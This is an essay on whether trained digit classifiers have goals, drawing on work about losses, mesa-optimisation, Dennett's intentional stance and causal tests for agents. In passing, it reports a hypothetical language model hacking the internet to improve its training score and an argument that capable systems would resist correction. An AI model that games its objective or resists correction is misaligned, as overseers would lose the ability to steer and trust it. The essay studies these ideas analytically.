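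and a training set the size of MNIST gives the answer for 60,000 of them. Nearly all the others are noise that no camera will ever produce, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. Still, for every new image of a digit, the answer depends on how the network happens to extend its examples.

Turner agreed that such a function is useful, because it gives exact gradients towards the outputs people want and could be used directly as a classifier. He added that some networks that fit all the examples could still be unsafe, which goes further than Kumar's worry about new images. His main objection was that a loss provides updates to a network, which is a different kind of thing from a desire for good classification. A loss therefore can't represent that desire, and it can be "aligned" with it only in the sense that its updates tend to push networks towards what people intend.

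Kumar asked what kind of thing a desire is, presuming that Turner's point was about more than format, such as whether a desire grades every possible answer to an image or only lists the correct one. Turner replied that he didn't know, but that a desire was not the same kind of thing as a loss.

Turner has a strong case if the desire is the bank's wish for cheaper processing, because that wish concerns the bank's accounts and the loss contains only outputs and labels. For the task, however, Kumar's claim has a clear meaning that people can check. If all the images are unambiguous, the program whose answers match the list has the lowest possible cross-entropy over all of them. Kumar's claim does need the labels as well as the formula. Turner allowed that some of his values might favour plans in which an AI classifies images in a certain way.

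### Four uses of "loss"

Turner has also separated four things that people mean when they talk about a loss.

| Use of "loss" | In a digit reader | Turner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A physical computation | Code that compares outputs with labels and changes the weights | Keep |
| A mathematical formula | Average cross-entropy over an idealised set of images | Keep |
| Something that represents a goal | "This loss is aligned with reading digits" | Drop it, and describe the network you want and why this loss would produce it |
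| Something a system cares about | "The network wants a low loss" | Spell out what exactly it would care about |

The loss is computed only during training, because a customer's cheque reaches the bank without a label to compare with the classifier's output. Even training doesn't require the value of the loss, since a program can compute the slopes of the loss directly from the probabilities the network reports and those recorded in the labels. Adding 5 to the loss on every image would leave the slopes unchanged, so training from the same starting weights would produce the same network.

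This makes the fourth use hard to apply. Turner distinguishes a system that cares about keeping the stored loss value low from one that cares about making predictions that match the labels. The first kind would gain from overwriting the stored value, but in a digit reader that value may not exist. The second kind fits the behaviour better, since a well-trained network that outputs 0.7 for 4 and 0.3 for 9 gives the same probabilities as someone paid according to cross-entropy would. But this doesn't show that the network cares about matching the labels, because a printed table of images and probabilities could contain the same numbers without caring about anything.

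Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, asks whether training could produce such caring in a much more capable system. His example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of a text. In principle, a successor could improve its score by hacking the internet and making all articles identical. Halberstadt thinks this unlikely because the hacking would improve the score only once the system did it very well, so there would be no small first steps for training to reinforce. A digit classifier could not learn to do anything similar, because its answers during training don't affect the images or the labels. He does accept that training can give a system goals, and that these may differ from the score, just as people use contraception even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

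### Falling short of the objective

Kumar's reservations about his own claim reappear in more general form in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, October 2025). The paper calls the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its specified objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". Stated formally, the assumption is that the trained network has the lowest expected loss that any function could have on the inputs it will receive in use.

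Four programs are needed to see how this fails. Let $\hat f$ be the trained network, $\tilde f$ the network of the same design with the lowest training loss, $f_c$ the network of that design with the lowest expected loss in use, and $f^*$ the best conceivable rule. If $L$ is the expected loss in use, then

$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \big[L(\hat f) - L(\tilde f)\big] + \big[L(\tilde f) - L(f_c)\big] + \big[L(f_c) - L(f^*)\big]$$

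The first bracket is the optimisation error, which arises because gradient descent stops before it reaches the minimum. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the set of training images is finite. The third is the approximation error, which arises because a network of fixed size can represent only some rules. Suppose the expected losses of the four programs, from $\hat f$ to $f^*$, are 0.032, 0.030, 0.015 and 0.010. The trained network's expected loss is then 0.022 higher than that of $f^*$, and 0.015 of this is estimation error.

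Maier and colleagues conclude that the assumption almost surely fails however well people specify the objective, and that misclassified images "must exist" in computer vision. The general conclusion is hard to dispute for any real digit classifier, but the argument is a little too strict in two places.

The optimisation error can be negative, although they state that none of the three errors can be. This is because a network stopped early may do better in use than the one that fits the training images best, as the pneumonia experiments suggest. The total can't be negative, though, and is extremely unlikely to be exactly zero.

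A network can also have a loss above the minimum without misreading any digits. A network that gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 on every clear image has a loss slightly above the ideal of zero, but it reads every image correctly.

The paper then calls for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. It argues that small gaps between an objective and people's intentions can become harmful under strong optimisation, and that capable systems would come to resist correction. This part of the argument assumes systems that can plan and act in the world, so it has little bearing on a program that names digits.

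Even if a digit classifier reached the lowest possible loss, and so satisfied its objective perfectly, that would not settle whether it pursued the objective.

### Purpose, goal and search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what people or processes optimised it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues see image classifiers the same way, because training optimises them for low error, but in general they do not optimise anything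 themselves.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes three kinds of objective. The base objective is what training selects for, which for a digit classifier is a low average loss. If training produces a network that itself runs a search, the objective of that search is the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the one the system appears from outside to pursue. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so having one is uninformative by itself.

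A network that turns pixels into scores doesn't need a mesa-objective. It goes through the same fixed steps for an untidy 8 as for a neat 1, and it stores nothing for the next image. These facts don't rule out a search, because the definition concerns internal structure, and a large enough network could in principle compare candidates within its layers. But Hubinger and colleagues give a reason, along with a toy model, to expect no search in simple tasks.

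Suppose a task comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs a completely different approach. Training has a total effort of $P$ to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of this on building a network that does an amount $x$ of searching whenever it runs, and spread the rest over the variants. Each variant then benefits from

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 1000$ and each unit of search takes ten units of training effort, so that $f(x) = 10x$. With two variants, a network without search gets 500 units of tuning for each, while one that puts all its training effort into search gets 100 units of search. With twenty variants, the figures are 50 and 100, so search does better. The model rests on many simplifications, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it explains why chess programs search through moves while a program for noughts and crosses can rely on fixed rules. Handwriting varies a great deal,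 but the same detectors for strokes and corners help with nearly all of it, so digit reading is more like a task with a small $N$.

Taken literally, the definition also counts the cheque reader as an optimiser, because it searches through possible readings of a cheque for the valid one with the lowest total penalty. But programmers wrote the search, and training only adjusted the penalties. Hubinger and colleagues discuss hard-coded search of this type as a possible design. Even a simple digit reader does a trivial search in its last step, when it picks the highest of ten scores.

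The cheque reader, however, searches for the reading that best fits the ink. It has no representation of the bank's money, and the search would run the same way if every answer were discarded. So a system can contain a search without having any goal about the world outside it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough for a system to have coherent objectives, but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

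Learning a wrong rule is also not evidence of having a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, the program might head for red objects instead, and if it plans its route, it makes sense to say it has the wrong goal. The network that sorted digits by colour failed for a similar reason, but it did no planning.

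### Does a goal help to predict the answers?

People can rarely inspect a system's inner workings as closely as this definition demands. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that depends only on how well an observer can predict the system's behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for doing so. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts from the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. One who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance really does have beliefs.

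The strategy seems to work on a digit reader. If we suppose that LeNet-5 wants to name the digit in each image and believes that this one shows a 7, we predict that it will answer "7". Such predictions would nearly always be right on MNIST. But we can make the same prediction with less effort from the design stance, because LeNet-5 is built to read digits and this is a 7.

Ascribing a goal to a classifier and knowing how it was trained can lead to different predictions about its errors. One program's training images contained no crossed sevens. An observer who ascribes to it a wish to read digits correctly will expect it to answer "7" to a crossed seven. When it answers "4", the observer can add that it must have believed it was looking at a 4, but this belief is inferred from the answer and did not help to predict it. Someone who knew how the program was trained would have expected trouble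 with crossed sevens.

Dennett applies the intentional stance broadly. His examples include thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and lightning, which an electrician described as wanting the best way to the ground. According to *The Intentional Stance* (2014), an essay critical of his position, he excludes his lectern because ascribing aims to it adds nothing to the predictions people can already make. The essay objects that he can't both define believers by the success of a stance and impose objective limits on who may take it. If the stance applies only where it adds predictive power, then it doesn't apply to the digit classifier either.

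The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a firmer rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He accepts talk of wants only when it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The link between stimulus and movement covers all the facts, so there is no reason to mention a desire for food. But suppose an animal digs in one place, climbs in another and lies in wait in a third. Those situations belong together because in each the animal can do something that will get it food.

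Images of a 7 have no single pixel pattern in common, so a digit reader's stimulus is more abstract than a chemical. But the images all show a 7 and the program always responds with the same output, so its behavior can be described without mentioning a result that it brings about by different means. That would change if the program asked for a second photograph when the first was blurred, turned up the light when the paper was dark, and consulted the written amount when the numerals were smudged. Bennett treats having a goal as a matter of degree, with some things falling "right off the bottom end of the scale", and an ordinary digit reader seems to be one of them.

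### What if the answers had different effects?

Predictions about a system's actual behaviour can't show whether it aims at a result or just happens to produce it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

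In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares and can step left or right on slippery ice. It ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Its chance of getting the cheese if it steps right is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and 0.30 if it steps left. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The two chances change places, and a mouse that is after cheese will start to step left once it has learned of the change. If it keeps stepping right, the cheese was not what it was after.

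For a digit classifier, the corresponding experiment is to change what happens after an answer. Suppose the classifier controls the gates of a post office sorting machine, and an engineer swaps two wires so that the answer "7" opens gate 1 and the answer "1" opens gate 7. A clerk who knows about the swap and wants the letters to arrive will press 1 for a 7. The trained network still answers "7", because its weights are frozen and the image contains no information about the wiring. It fails the test, and so would a more accurate network.

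The training process gives a different result, because it adapts to changes in how outputs affect the loss. If the developers now compute the loss from the gate that opens instead of the answer, and train again, gradient descent will produce a network that answers "1" to images of a 7. But training doesn't adapt to changes in what happens to the letters. If the engineer swaps the wires and nobody changes the loss, another training run with the same starting weights and images will produce the old network. Only the post office as a whole adapts to what happens to the letters, because its staff notice the lost mail.

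Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about thermostats. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its creation process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also count the training process in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) as an agent, but generally not the frozen program it produces. They write that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

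This makes the answer depend on where one draws the boundary, and a bank could move that boundary without noticing. Suppose it retrains its cheque reader every month and treats an amount as correct unless the depositor complains. Depositors complain much more often when the bank credits them with too little than when it credits them with too much. Amounts that are too high would therefore enter the training set as correct, and the cheque reader would drift towards them. If depositors began to report both kinds of error, the drift would stop. Each month's network is frozen, but the monthly retraining cycle adapts to the effects of its own answers. Maier and colleagues mention such feedback, which they call performativity, as another way training can miss its objective.

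The verdict also depends on which quantities the investigator includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model leaves out the quantity a system really optimises, the test will identify one of that quantity's causes as the goal. An investigator who recorded which gates opened but not the loss might conclude that the goal of the second training run was the right gate.

A general model that reads digits might pass without retraining. Its user can write in the prompt that gates 1 and 7 have swapped places and that the letters should still arrive, and a capable model would probably change its answer. The narrow network has no input for this information.

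### A function without a goal

The frozen network can make mistakes even if it has no goal, because a mistake requires only a standard, and an artefact's function provides one. We can say that an alarm clock has failed when it rings an hour late without supposing that it wanted to ring on time.

A thing can get its function from design, as a clock does, or from selection, as a heart does. A trained network gets its function from both. People designed it to read digits, and gradient descent kept whatever weights lowered the loss on the training images. The two usually agree, but they differed in the network that sorted digits by colour. It did what training had selected for and failed to do what its designers wanted. Both statements are true whether or not the network had a goal of its own.

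Dennett ties goals closely to function. As Bennett reports his view, a machine can have "desires" only because of facts about what its owners want it for. Bennett disagrees, at least for animals. He argues that people ascribed wants to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution, and that an animal's behavior across actual and possible situations justifies doing so.

Suppose a company sells the same digit classifier to a bank and to a toymaker, who uses it in a game where children win by drawing a 7 that the classifier misreads. Its function depends on who owns it, just as the hospital risk score suited the finance department but failed the nurses, while its answer to any given image stays the same. If its goal also depended on what its owner wanted, the classifier would have gained a new goal without any change in itself or its behaviour. It seems more natural to say that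 only its function has changed.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some recent research tries to quantify how goal-directed a system is, mostly with language models in mind. The measures give conflicting results when applied to a digit classifier.

MacDermott and colleagues define a decision as goal-directed towards a result to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this result" predicts the decision well. By this definition, LeNet-5 would presumably score very high, with correct answers as the result. The causal test leads to the opposite conclusion because it depends on what the network would do if its answers had other effects, while this definition can be satisfied by the answers the network actually gives.

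Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the definition on other grounds. If there is no cheese in the maze, or if every path leads to the same place, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one with a plan. They also doubt that anyone can separate a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. The digit classifier has a simple version of this problem. "Name the digit that most people see" and "match the label in the file" are different goals, but they rarely require different answers on the MNIST test set. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

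They find a similar difficulty in methods that look inside a network for signs of a goal. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had learned from either sparse or frequent feedback, and treated sparse feedback as the mark of goal-directedness. Such a method still depends on someone choosing which systems count as having goals.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of the problem by separating willingness from ability. It compares a system's performance on a task with what the system could achieve by using its capabilities fully. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. A model that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has. This measure works for systems that take a task as part of their input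 and have skills that researchers can test separately. A digit classifier has one skill and always uses it in the same way, so a classifier that gets half its digits wrong would score as well as LeNet-5.

Good performance is even weaker evidence about the goals of more capable systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objectives may behave well because good behaviour happens to serve them. A digit classifier could do this only if it had some objective besides naming digits and its answers could advance that objective.

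*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, includes a scale for whether a system forms and keeps a stable goal. The lowest level is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive", which fairly describes a trained digit classifier that uses fixed weights to turn pixels into ten scores.
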